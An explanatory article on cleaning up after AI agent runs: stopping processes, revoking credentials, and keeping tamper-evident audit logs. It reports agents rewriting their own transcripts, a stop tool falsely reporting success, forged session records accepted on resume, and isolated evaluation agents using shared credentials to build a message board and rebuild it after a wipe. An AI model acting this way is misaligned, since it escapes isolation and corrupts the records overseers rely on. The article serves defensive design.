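# What Persists After an AI Agent Run: Workspace Files, Snapshots, External Sessions, Credentials and Audit Records

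## What a run leaves behind and who owns it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling online services, and chooses each action based on the result of the last. An agent run is one execution of such a system on a task, from its first instruction until it stops acting. When a run ends, much of what it made or opened remains, including edited files, saved copies of the machine it worked on, logins at other services, access tokens and logs. A remnant is anything that still exists, in any system, because of a run that has ended. Some remnants are dangerous to keep and others are dangerous to destroy, and the person closing the run can often delete only a few of them.

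### How a run works

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, calls the model, carries out the tool calls in its output, returns the results and repeats the cycle. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this cycle in *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). Some tools are local, such as a shell command or a file edit, and can run directly on the user's machine or in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. The files that the agent can read and write there are its workspace. Other tools perform operations at online services, which many harnesses reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to services that other parties run.

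Suppose a developer hands a coding agent a ticket that describes a bug in how a program reads dates. The harness starts a sandbox, clones the repository into it and sends the model the ticket text and descriptions of the available tools. The model first requests a run of the test suite, and the harness runs the tests in the sandbox and returns the failure message. After some rounds of reading files, editing one and rerunning the tests, the agent pushes a branch to the code-hosting service GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch, which a colleague can review. It then calls the ticket system's interface to post a comment with the link and move the ticket to "in review". Its last message reports the fix.

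By then the work has left traces in several places. The sandbox holds the edited files, the test output and any packages the agent installed. GitHub holds the branch, the pull request and any automated checks the push triggered. The ticket system holds the comment and the new status. The harness has written a transcript of prompts, model output, tool calls and tool results. The tokens used to access GitHub and the ticket system still work.

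*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on undoing agents' mistakes, divides what an agent changes into local and remote state. Local state is the files and running processes inside the sandbox. Remote state is whatever the agent changed at external services. It belongs to the service provider, and the agent can see and alter it only through the provider's API. Whoever closes a run therefore has full control of the local state but can change the remote state only through requests the provider accepts.

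### What "the run ended" can mean

People use the phrase for at least six different events, and different things survive each one. Vendors add to the confusion by using "session" for an agent's whole conversation, which a user can often reopen and continue.

A run may seem to be over when the model has only stopped replying. In Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's infrastructure, a session becomes "idle" when it completes its work and "terminated" only after an unrecoverable error or when someone archives it. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session is also idle while the agent waits for a user to approve a tool call, and it can be idle while a workflow it started is still open. An idle status therefore does not prove that the work is over. Everything survives at this stage, and Anthropic notes that the platform also saves a checkpoint of the idle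 session's container.

An agent may keep running after the user closes its window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends an ordinary session when the user closes its terminal, but a separate supervisor process runs background sessions. Every way of detaching from a background session that Anthropic's *Agent view* lists, including the command "/exit", leaves it running. If the agent was repeating a task on a timer, the next repetition still starts on schedule. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that an agent in a GitHub cloud sandbox can also keep working after the user closes the laptop.

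When the process exits, data held only in memory is lost, but anything written to disk remains. Claude Code continuously saves its transcript to files on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation of saved sessions, resuming a session restores the conversation, the model and any scheduled tasks that have not expired. It does not rerun a tool call that the exit interrupted. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) reports that restarting a team of Claude Code agents ends every teammate's process but leaves the task list on disk. Claude Code's supervisor stops the process of a finished background session after about an hour without an attached user, and a reply starts it again. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line agents and found that a task's identifier refers to a wrapper, so the underlying process can keep running after the task is reported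 as stopped.

Pausing, stopping and deleting a sandbox are separate actions. When a customer pauses a sandbox on E2B, a company that provides them for agents, E2B saves the disk and memory, including running processes and loaded variables, and keeps them until the customer kills the sandbox. Customers can also choose to save only the disk. Both modes drop connections to clients outside the sandbox, according to E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, but this does not log the agent out, and the service at the other end may still accept the login. Stopping a container ends its processes and normally leaves its disk in place until somebody removes it. It does not affect work that has already left the machine. For example, when a user stops a session of GitHub's cloud agent, GitHub ends the job and preserves the commits the agent has pushed.

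Deleting a session means nearly opposite things in different products. In Managed Agents, deleting a session removes its record, its events, its sandbox and the files it produced, but keeps the files the customer uploaded, the agent's memory stores and the vaults that hold its credentials. In Claude Code's agent view, deleting a background session removes the separate working copy that the program made for it, including any uncommitted changes, but keeps the transcript. GitHub lets users archive its cloud agent's sessions but not delete them.

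### The five kinds of remnant

Workspace files are the most visible kind of leftover. In the bug-fixing run they include the edited source and the new test, along with build output, logs and any notes the agent wrote for itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) classes tool outputs, session history and log files as ephemeral state, but warns that they can contain sensitive information and that an update to the agent's memory can make them permanent. A later agent that starts in the same workspace inherits the code, tests and notes, and perhaps the shell history, as the set-up of *SWE-Residual* (2026) illustrates.

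A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and sometimes its memory, that can be used to restore the sandbox. It captures the workspace at one moment, so a file the user later deletes is still in the snapshot. A snapshot that includes memory may also contain tokens that were never written to disk.

An external session is state at a connected system that lets a client continue without authenticating again, such as the login that the ticket system in the example keeps open for the agent. A credential is a secret or key that proves authority to a system, such as an API key, an access token or an SSH key. Both can carry leftover access, which is authority that outlasts the run that needed it. Revocation ends a credential's leftover access by making the credential invalid at the system that accepts it, before it would expire. Deleting a copy of the credential leaves that access in place.

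How much access remains after a run depends on whose credentials the agent used. Claude Code's background sessions use the same stored credentials as the user's own sessions, so revoking them after a run would also lock out the user. Managed Agents keeps tokens for connected services in a vault, separate from the session. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, the platform refreshes these tokens, so a forgotten one may not expire by itself.

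The audit record lets others establish later what a run did and on whose authority. Its main part is usually the transcript, but connected systems also contribute to it. For example, GitHub's cloud agent signs its commits, names the person who started the task as co-author and links to the session log in each commit message.

The pull request and the ticket comment also meet the definition of a remnant, but they are the work the developer asked for, and a reviewer decides what happens to them.

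It is harder to determine who owns a remnant than where it is stored. The owner is the party with the right to decide what happens to the remnant, which is often stored on someone else's disks. GitHub's *Copilot Memory* states that the preferences its assistant stores about a user belong to the organization or enterprise that grants the user's licence, whose administrators can export or delete them. Few vendors state a rule this plainly. The table shows the usual arrangement, which a contract or an employer's policy can change. It uses two terms from records management. A retention period is how long the holder keeps a remnant before deleting it, and a legal hold is a duty to suspend deletion because the material may be needed in a dispute or investigation.

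| Remnant | Where it lies | Who owns it | Who can delete it | Main risk of keeping it | Main risk of destroying it | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | Sandbox disk or the user's machine | The person or organization that ordered the run | The owner, or the sandbox host when it removes the disk | Secrets and stale notes reach later runs | Loss of work that exists nowhere else | Move the results out, delete the rest |
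| Snapshots | Storage of the sandbox provider or the operator | The customer, while the provider holds the copy | The customer, through the provider's interface | Hidden copies of secrets, and processes that can start again | Loss of the means to reconstruct the machine | Delete, unless there is a stated reason to restore or investigate |
| External sessions | Servers of the connected system | The service, which gives the account holder a right to end them | The account holder or the service's administrator | Leftover access without a fresh login | Interruption of other work under the same login | Close |
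| Credentials | Vaults, configuration files and process memory, with the record of validity at the accepting system | The account holder or the organization that issued them | Any holder can delete a copy; only the account holder or an administrator can revoke | Leftover access, for the agent or for a thief | Failure of other runs and people that share them | Revoke if issued for this run; replace or narrow if shared |
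| Audit records | The user's machine, the agent platform, company log stores | The organization answerable for the run | Depends on the product: user, administrator or nobody | Exposure of prompts, personal data and secrets in tool output | No proof of what happened, or breach of a legal hold | Keep for a set retention period, with restricted access |

The last row covers more copies than people tend to expect. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can sync agent sessions to GitHub.com, and turning syncing off later leaves the existing copies there until somebody deletes them. Microsoft's *Save, sync, and query session history* cautions that the filter that strips secrets from those copies may miss some. Sessions of GitHub's cloud agent are visible by default to anyone with access to the repository. Since July 2026, a public preview has also let large customers stream prompts, responses and tool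 calls into their own systems (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). Three parties may therefore hold copies of one conversation, each with different powers to delete them.

### Why deleting the sandbox settles only part of the matter

If the developer deletes the sandbox after the bug fix, the local files and processes disappear. The branch, the pull request, the comment and the ticket's new status remain, as do the results and logs of the automated checks, which GitHub keeps for 90 days by default. Data on the agent platform can also be deleted in parts. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says customers can delete sessions and, separately, the files they uploaded.

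The developer's options for the remote items depend on the provider. In Jira, a widely used ticket system, adding comments, deleting one's own comments and deleting everyone's comments are separate permissions, according to Atlassian's *Voters, watchers, comment, and attachment permissions*, so an agent's account may be able to post a comment but not delete it. Pull requests are harder to clean up. If the agent committed a password by mistake, the developer can rewrite the branch's history and push the clean version, but the push fails on the internal references behind pull requests, which GitHub marks as read-only. Only GitHub's support staff can remove those references, and they do so only for sensitive data and only if replacing the affected credentials would not be enough, according to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*. Support staff cannot remove copies in other people's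 clones and forks. GitHub therefore advises revoking the secret first, which may make the rest of the work unnecessary.

Restoring an old snapshot of the sandbox does not undo changes the agent made to remote services. Guo and colleagues compared four systems that checkpoint sandboxes, including E2B, and none managed the state of remote services. In their example, an agent updates a database and writes a local report of its changes. After a restore, the report is gone but the database updates remain. Their own system places a proxy between the harness and the service. For each change to a database, the proxy saves the old values of the rows, executes the change and records which rows it affected, in a single transaction. To roll back, it applies the opposite changes in reverse order, and it refuses in advance any request it could not reverse.

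This works where an operation can be cleanly undone. The prototype covers SQL databases, and it is hard to see how to undo a ticket comment that has already gone out to colleagues by email. The method also leaves remnants of its own, because the saved rows include data that the agent was supposed to delete.

### Why agents make an old problem harder

Administrators were cleaning up abandoned accounts and forgotten virtual machines long before agents existed. With an ordinary script, they could read the code, see what it would open and write the matching clean-up. An agent chooses its actions during the run, and Guo and colleagues point out that, unlike a conventional program, it writes and executes commands without human review. An administrator can't tell from the instruction "fix this bug" whether the agent will start a test server or schedule a job to check the build tomorrow.

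An operating system does much of this cleanup automatically, reclaiming a program's memory and closing its open files when the program exits. Agents have taken over many of an operating system's functions without acquiring equivalent safeguards. Li and colleagues looked in deployed agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found a full equivalent for 11 and none for 65. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections such as resource quotas and tamper-proof audit. The study covers security in general and does not measure how well agents clean up, but it suggests why a harness cannot be relied on to clean up without being told to.

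Keeping track of what runs leave behind is harder when there are many of them. Anthropic reports that the software company Notion has dozens of agent tasks running in parallel on its service. One task can start several sub-agents, which Claude Code's overview screen does not list separately. People lose track under these conditions, and GitHub suggests that users ask their session history questions such as "What agent tasks did I run last week?" Someone who logged in to a service by hand might remember to log out, but if an agent opened the connection during a run that nobody watched, there may be nobody who remembers to close it.

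*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on lasting state in agents, which it takes to include credentials, permissions and audit trails as well as memory. These works concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or relinquishing it. The survey does not cover the whole field, so this imbalance is only indicative. One danger it describes is a cached credential that grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

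One advantage agents have over a person at a keyboard is that the harness can log every tool call as it happens. That log is the natural place to start looking for remnants, but it misses activity that a command starts outside the harness. For example, it may show the command that started a background job but not what the job did afterwards.

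## Stopping the run and listing what it touched

The first step in closing a run is to stop everything that can still act, because a surviving process can create files, tokens and jobs after someone has listed the existing ones. That includes the main loop, sub-agents, processes that commands left running, and queued work. A single stop button rarely stops them all.

### The main loop, the queue and the sub-agents

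*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes what a stop should guarantee, based on a desktop harness that Joshi built and on manual tests of ten others. Once the harness accepts the stop, it should start no more tools, send no more requests to the model, stop the sub-agents and withdraw any approval question still on the screen. An open approval question is easy to overlook, and a colleague who clicks "Allow" ten minutes later may still run the step. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can also start one more tool after the stop, so checking before every tool start and every model request is safer.

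Joshi's own harness did not meet this standard. In a mode that runs one task and exits, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and completed its side effect.

Killing the harness may leave messages in its queue. Users and other agents can send messages while an agent works, and Joshi requires those messages to survive a restart so that none are lost. As a result, a stopped agent can receive new work the next time it starts. It is therefore best to block new messages and timers before ending the loop.

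Anthropic's *Session event stream* defines an interrupt as an event that stops the agent mid-execution, but in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, an interrupt does not end a workflow that the agent has started. The operator has to wait for the workflow to finish or send a message asking the agent to stop it, which relies on the model to carry out the request. Deleting the session while the workflow is running may fail, and Anthropic warns that if the deletion succeeds, no event will report that the workflow ended.

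When a run has sub-agents, the orchestrating agent has to stop first, because cancelling sub-agents one at a time can start new ones. In the system that *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes, the orchestrator can cancel a sub-agent by killing its process. The system then marks the subtask as cancelled and lets the tasks waiting for it go ahead. The cancelled entry stays in the task graph by default, which helps when someone later lists what ran.

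Other agents may already have read what the stopped agent produced. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, tested this in a smart-home service where a planning agent issued a corrupted device schedule. When they blocked the planner's output after an assistant had read it, 13 wrong lamp commands per run still got through. Stopping the whole team let none through but also shut down the assistant, which is acceptable when the aim is to close the entire run. In their workflow tests, clearing the queue would not have been enough. Agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alarm came, and the rest would have come from work that had not yet started.

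Zhan and colleagues also describe a much larger case from July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but the agents used shared credentials for a package repository to build a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Stopping running agents does little if the system keeps starting new ones with the same access.

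### A stop that reported success

Processes started by shell commands are harder to stop than the loop that started them. Li and colleagues tested this in *Ring-0 by Default*, their October 2026 study of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Its thirteen experiments aimed to show which limits these programs enforce in code and which hold only if the model follows them.

Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. A local relay connected all three programs to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and kept the API key outside the container. The researchers used a fixed version of each program and tested its permission modes separately. In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued the program's own tool calls, which shows how the program behaves independently of a model's choices. In real-model runs, the model chose the actions, and the researchers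 ran each combination five times. One experiment also used the model as a permission monitor that judged a scripted agent's actions.

The researchers judged the results by inspecting the container's processes, files and saved session state. They did not rely on the tools' own messages because one tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the program had rejected.

In five scripted tests of task-stopping per program, each program gave the same result every time. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running as a child of init, the first process on a Linux system. Codex CLI stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. If a harness kills only the wrapper shell that a task's identifier refers to, the operating system gives the orphaned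 command a new parent, and the command keeps running.

The researchers ran each program only five times, and they calculate that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The finding also applies to particular versions (Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0) running without their interactive interfaces, and the vendors, whom the researchers notified, may since have changed them. A user of the code editor Cursor reported a similar problem in a forum post, *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*. The user describes asking an agent to run "sleep 300" and pressing the stop button, after which the command kept running under systemd, the program that manages services on many Linux machines.

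If the run had its own container, stopping the container ends every process inside it, even if the harness's record of its tasks is wrong. On a developer's own machine, the harness can start each run in a Linux control group, which keeps track of a process's descendants even after their parents exit. Killing processes by name is riskier. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports two trials in which Claude Code ended its own session this way. The command line that started the agent contained the full task prompt, including the name of the script the agent was trying to kill, so the search pattern also matched the agent's own process.

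Whatever method is used to stop the run, the process table is worth saving first, with each process's parent, command line and open connections, because those entries disappear once the processes are killed.

### Why a cancellation proves little

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents. Khan wrote small test programs without any model, cancelled each run while a tool was working and checked whether the tool's effect still happened. Every framework had at least one configuration in which the effect happened after the caller had seen the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this occurred with tools running on a separate worker thread. Three of the five cancelled cleanly when the tool was asynchronous code that Python could interrupt, so the same stop command can work for one tool and fail for another. When runs timed out instead, an effect happened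 after the caller had received the timeout in three frameworks.

Khan's remedy is to route every side effect through a separate program that rejects any from a cancelled run. The program blocked all the violations in the tests, but it cannot stop side effects from a tool that bypasses it.

Work already sent to another machine is harder to stop. MCP and A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, both treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which a run still acts after it appears to have stopped. The run places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation at a provider. The controller then receives confirmation that cancellation succeeded, revokes the run's token and detects that the local process has exited. A remote worker later picks up the message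 and completes the reservation. Zhu and Wang therefore allow three answers to whether a run has stopped: yes, no and unknown, and they never let a timeout change "unknown" to "yes".

### Building the list from four sources

Once the run appears to have stopped, the next step is to list what it left behind, starting with the harness's tool-call log. In Managed Agents, for example, the session is an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, which Anthropic stores separately from the sandbox. For the bug-fixing run described earlier, such a log would list the cloned repository, the branch, the pull request, the comment and the names of the systems involved.

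Shell commands leave the largest gaps in the log. If the agent ran a script called "check_build.sh" that added a job to the machine's schedule for tomorrow morning, the log would contain only the command and perhaps the word "done". Somebody would have to read the script or check the schedule to find the job. Some activity may not appear in the conversation at all. Joshi describes harnesses that start a command before the model's reply is complete. If a network failure then cuts off the reply, the harness tries again, and the first command can keep running under an identifier that the model never received.

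Records from the operating system and the network fill part of this gap. The schedule shows tomorrow's job, the file system shows what changed since the run began, and a proxy or firewall log shows which hosts the sandbox contacted. Periodic checks miss processes that start and finish between them. When Li and colleagues sampled the process table during file reads, they missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes. They also caution that Linux records a process's environment variables when the process starts, so a token that a program sets later won't appear in that record. A network log normally shows that the sandbox connected to GitHub, but the traffic is encrypted, so the log can't show whether the agent created a branch or a new access key. Anything stored inside the sandbox has to be copied out before the sandbox is deleted.

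An identity provider verifies the identity of users and programs and issues them tokens. Its list of issued tokens can include ones that the agent obtained through a shell command and that the tool log shows only as text. The list does not include keys that a connected system issued itself, such as an SSH key the agent added to a GitHub account. It also does not show everything done with a token. As Zhu and Wang point out, the agent may have used a token to create another, or to start a job that never needs to present the token again. If the agent worked under the developer's own login, its tokens may look just like the developer's.

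The connected systems' own lists of branches, comments, keys, active logins, webhooks and cloud machines are the best evidence of what exists now. But somebody has to know which systems to check, and an entry made under a shared account may not show which run created it. Lists from two systems can also both be correct and still miss something passing between them. Zhu and Wang give the example of one provider that reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another that reports an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives.

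The sources work best together. The log supplies the first set of systems, and the network record adds any host that the log does not account for. The person closing the run then queries each system and the identity provider for everything created under the run's accounts, from the run's start until a little after its end, to catch the late effects that Khan measured. Items that appear in only one source deserve the closest look. A token that doesn't match any tool call may be a harmless refresh, or it may belong to a process that nobody has found yet.

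### One identifier for the whole run

Most of this investigation is unnecessary if everything the run creates carries the same identifier. The harness generates the identifier before the first instruction and adds it to the sandbox name, token descriptions, branch name, cloud resource tags and job names. Finding what the run left behind then requires only a search for that identifier in each system. The harness should add the identifier itself wherever it can, because a model may fail to follow an instruction to do so.

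TanStack's *Reaping & Retention (Advanced)*, part of the documentation for a set of open-source programming libraries, describes how to clean up detached runs, which continue after the user has disconnected. The application keeps a record linking each run's identifier to its sandbox. A clean-up function uses this record to find the sandbox, then reads a journal there to check whether the agent has finished. If the record names no sandbox, the function cannot check this, so it leaves the run alone until a time limit expires. The application's developer must schedule the function; otherwise, an abandoned sandbox can keep running up charges indefinitely.

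The identifier also helps find processes inside the sandbox. Li and colleagues recommend finding a process by a marker in its command line. Picking the newest process is unreliable because the agent may have run other commands since. A random identifier is much less likely than a script name to match an unrelated process, although it will match the harness if it appears in the harness's command line.

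Sub-agents need their parent's identifier as well as their own, and a resumed session, which counts as a new run, should refer to the old one. Some things will still go unlabelled. A script written by the agent may create a cloud machine without tags, some systems have no field for a label, and a token shared by several runs cannot carry the identifier of just one. Finding these still requires a search by account and time, but labelling leaves far fewer things to search for.

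### The closing order

The steps of closing a run depend on one another, because some of them destroy what others need. Working backwards from those dependencies gives this order:

1. Stop the run. Until it stops, the list can grow and the agent can reopen whatever somebody closes.
2. Export the record before deleting the sandbox or session that holds it. In Managed Agents, a file written at the very end can take a few seconds to appear in the session's file list, so Anthropic advises checking that the expected files are there first.
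3. Close external sessions, scheduled jobs and webhooks while there is still authority to close them. Doing so usually takes an authenticated request, and the run's own credential may be the only one at hand with the necessary rights.
4. Revoke the credentials. After that, copies of them in files and snapshots no longer open anything, and there is less urgency about deleting those copies.
5. Decide on the files and snapshots. They come this late because they may hold the only trace of a job or key that the list missed.
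6. Check the result in each system.

TanStack's clean-up function follows part of this sequence. For a finished run, it saves the transcript and then destroys the sandbox. If the sandbox isn't destroyed, no later sweep tries again, and the only notice is a line in the log. Without the final check, such a failure would go unnoticed.

### When somebody suspects a compromise

The usual order assumes that nobody is misusing the run's access. If an attacker may have the run's credentials, or the agent is acting against instructions, revocation comes before exporting logs, because the credentials keep working until they are revoked. After that, the run's own credential can no longer be used to close its sessions, so an administrator has to close them with a separate one. That credential has to be created before the emergency and kept out of the sandbox and any system the agent could read.

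Zhu and Wang's shutdown procedure also begins by withdrawing the run's authority at the source, so that nobody can issue new rights under it. Each provider then blocks actions that depend on the old authority, and after that the procedure accounts for outstanding work. In their tests, withdrawing authority at the source alone did not stop an action that was already scheduled, but adding the block at the provider did. An administrator who revokes first must therefore still find and close the sessions and queued jobs. The procedure is for shutdowns in general, and Zhu and Wang did not test it against an attacker.

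There may be very little time to stop a run. In the smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, the first preventable wrong command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm, and in their main experiments the slowest 1% of control messages to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or more. No one can revoke a list of tokens by hand that quickly, which is a reason to prepare a single command that revokes everything under one run identifier. Revocation is also hard to undo, so a reversible hold may be a better first step when the suspicion is weak. The *Airlock* system can pause a task or hold back its outgoing actions, and release them if the alarm is false.

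Revoking credentials first does not alter the evidence. The sandbox and its logs should stay in place until someone has exported the record, which matters more than usual in a suspected compromise.

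## Saving an audit record the agent cannot rewrite

Exporting the record comes second in the closing order because later steps delete the systems that hold it. Someone who was absent should be able to reconstruct the run from the exported record without having to trust the agent. A typical transcript contains much of the detail needed, but an outsider has little reason to believe it.

### What the record has to answer

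The table lists six questions that come up whenever somebody disputes a run. For each one, the right-hand column names a place to look other than the records the agent's own harness wrote.

| Question | Fields that answer it | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person or system that started the run, and the account they used | Identity provider's login records |
| Which agent and version? | Run identifier, agent identifier, model, harness version, tool descriptions, permission mode | Deployment records |
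| On which authority? | Identifier, scope, issuer and expiry of the token or grant | Authorization server |
| What did the agent request? | Tool, target, the arguments that determine the effect, time, identifier of the call | Proxy or gateway log |
| What took effect? | Success, failure or no answer, and the identifier of whatever the call created | Log of the connected system |
| What did a person approve? | Approver, time, and the exact action or batch covered | Authorization server |

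Several of these fields come from a draft standard. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum for every audit event: the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the authorization decision, the time, an identifier that links related records, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. The draft also advises services to log a token's identifier or hash, never the full token. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft.

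*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this minimum requires the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. An entry reading "send email" would satisfy it without naming the recipient. In the bug-fixing run, "push to GitHub" is similarly uninformative unless the entry also names the repository, branch and commit.

### Requests, effects and approvals

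A log entry written when a tool call starts records only what the agent requested. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) reports that in one developer's work with a coding agent, 40 of 3,548 requested file edits never succeeded. A log that recorded edits when they were requested would have listed all 40 as changes to the code.

Their remedy is to write two entries for each change. The first marks the request as "proposed". The second marks it as "acknowledged" if the tool reported success, "rejected" if it reported failure, or "timed out" if no answer came. The record has to leave the outcome of a timed-out request open, because a tool can still make the change after the caller has given up, as the cancellation tests in the previous section showed.

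Even an acknowledgement is only the tool's report, as recorded by the harness. The IETF draft *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026) proposes pairing a signed record of the authorized request with a closing record of the request actually sent. Comparing the two would expose a request that changed after approval. An investigator still needs the receiving system's log to learn whether that system carried out the request.

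Approvals need similar care. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's written policy is more specific. Before the agent sends an external email with an attachment, a person must approve a grant, issued by the authorization server, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, three logs agree. The authorization server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the send at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15, to the same recipient and with a matching attachment.

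For another email, the agent's log has only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the authorization server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. The confirmation shows that a person or a program clicked a button under the user's account. Kasselman and colleagues also say that an agent must not treat such a click as sufficient authorization by itself. Neither a chat confirmation nor a grant in the server's log shows what the approver understood.

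### Why the transcript alone is weak evidence

Usually only the harness writes the transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that ran the agent. Thirteen had no such record at all, and the other three kept an append-only log written by that same program. A language model made these judgements from the source code, citing file and line, and a model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

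A transcript can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and asks the model for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument in the call. The saved records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness.

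An agent may also be able to change the file. Li and colleagues tested this with three command-line agents. In bypass mode, the least restrictive permission setting, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts. Gemini CLI did not, but only because a filter on certain shell commands happened to block the attempt. The researchers found no protection on the transcript itself.

A more serious problem appeared when Li and colleagues placed a forged record in a saved session and resumed it. All three tools loaded the forgery as though the user had written it, in eight of eight runs each. They ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked an entry's format but not its origin. An altered transcript can therefore mislead an investigator about the last run and give instructions to the next one. Altering it requires write access to the user's files, which is a barrier to outsiders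 but not to an agent running under the user's account.

Nobody should resume a finished session to ask the agent what it did, because doing so would add to the record, and the agent might act on an entry that the user never wrote. Copying the transcript and reading the copy avoids both problems.

Careful reading cannot replace a safeguard against tampering. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, by removing, changing or inventing an entry, and gave the altered and original versions to separate readers. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had revised the alterations until another model could not pick them out side by side with the originals, so clumsier tampering would be easier to spot.

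### How a hash chain exposes a later change

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a fixed-length value. The same input always gives the same value, a slightly different input gives an entirely different one, and the function's design is meant to make it infeasible to find a second input that gives the same result. Each log entry stores a hash computed from the entry before it and its own event:

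`hash = SHA-256(previous hash, event)`

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value. The writer and checker must also convert each event to bytes in exactly the same way, with the fields in a fixed order, because a stray space would change the result.

Suppose that in the bug-fixing run GitHub had rejected the agent's push, and somebody later edits the log to hide this.

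| Entry | Event as first written | Stored hash | Event after the edit | Hash on recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests push of the branch | A1 | Unchanged | A1 |
| 2 | GitHub rejects the push | A2 | GitHub accepts the push | B2 |
| 3 | Agent comments that the fix is ready | A3 | Unchanged | B3 |

Starting at the top, the checker computes A1 for the first entry, which matches the log. For the second, it computes B2 where the log has A2, so something at this point has changed. The third event is untouched, but its hash depends on the previous one, so computing it from B2 gives B3, which doesn't match either. Khan and K S ran this kind of test on a real log of 42,398 events. They changed one acknowledgement in the middle, and the check detected the change.

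A more careful editor would also replace A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The log would then pass every check because its hashes would match its events again. Anyone who can write to the whole log can do this in moments, since the formula isn't secret. Deleting entries from the end is even easier because the remaining chain is still valid.

### What an outside copy or signature adds

Keeping the last hash somewhere the cleverer editor cannot reach makes the rewrite detectable. If a colleague's system received A3 when the run ended, a log that now ends in B3 is not the original. This one short value is enough to reveal a change to any entry before it. It cannot reveal changes to entries written after the latest outside copy, so a long run should send out its newest hash at intervals, not just at the end.

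A signature protects a log only if whoever might rewrite the log cannot use the signing key. If the harness signs its own log and the agent can use the harness's key, the agent can rewrite the log and sign the new version. A timestamping service solves this by signing the log's last hash together with the time, using a key the operator does not have. The signature proves that this version of the log existed by that time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists such services among the possible outside anchors, along with public append-only logs like the ones that track website certificates.

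How independent the copy's storage must be depends on who needs to trust the record. If a company worries only about its agent, a log server that the agent has no credentials for may be enough. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes such a design, in which a gateway on a separate machine decides whether to allow each tool call and adds its decision to a hash chain. Kodathala concedes that someone with full control of the gateway's database could rewrite the whole chain unnoticed unless another party holds the latest hash. A customer or regulator who distrusts the company would want that party to be independent of it.

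These measures don't help when an event never entered the log or was false when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness write false logs in 28 runs. In half of them it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained logging system with outside anchoring, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the system protects the events it receives but cannot detect whether any are missing.

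Zhao proves a general version of the point by comparing two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sent two approved emails. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log, its signatures and its chain are identical in both histories, so no rule that reads only this log can correctly confirm that every email had approval. Confirming that requires a record from a system the third email had to pass through, such as the mail gateway. Disproving it is easier, because one genuine email and a complete approval log with no matching grant are enough.

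A logger separate from the harness supplies a record the agent cannot rewrite. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues placed such a logger at the two points every harness has to use. One part logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other logged every process started and every file changed. They compared this outside log with the harness's own record. Events found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered.

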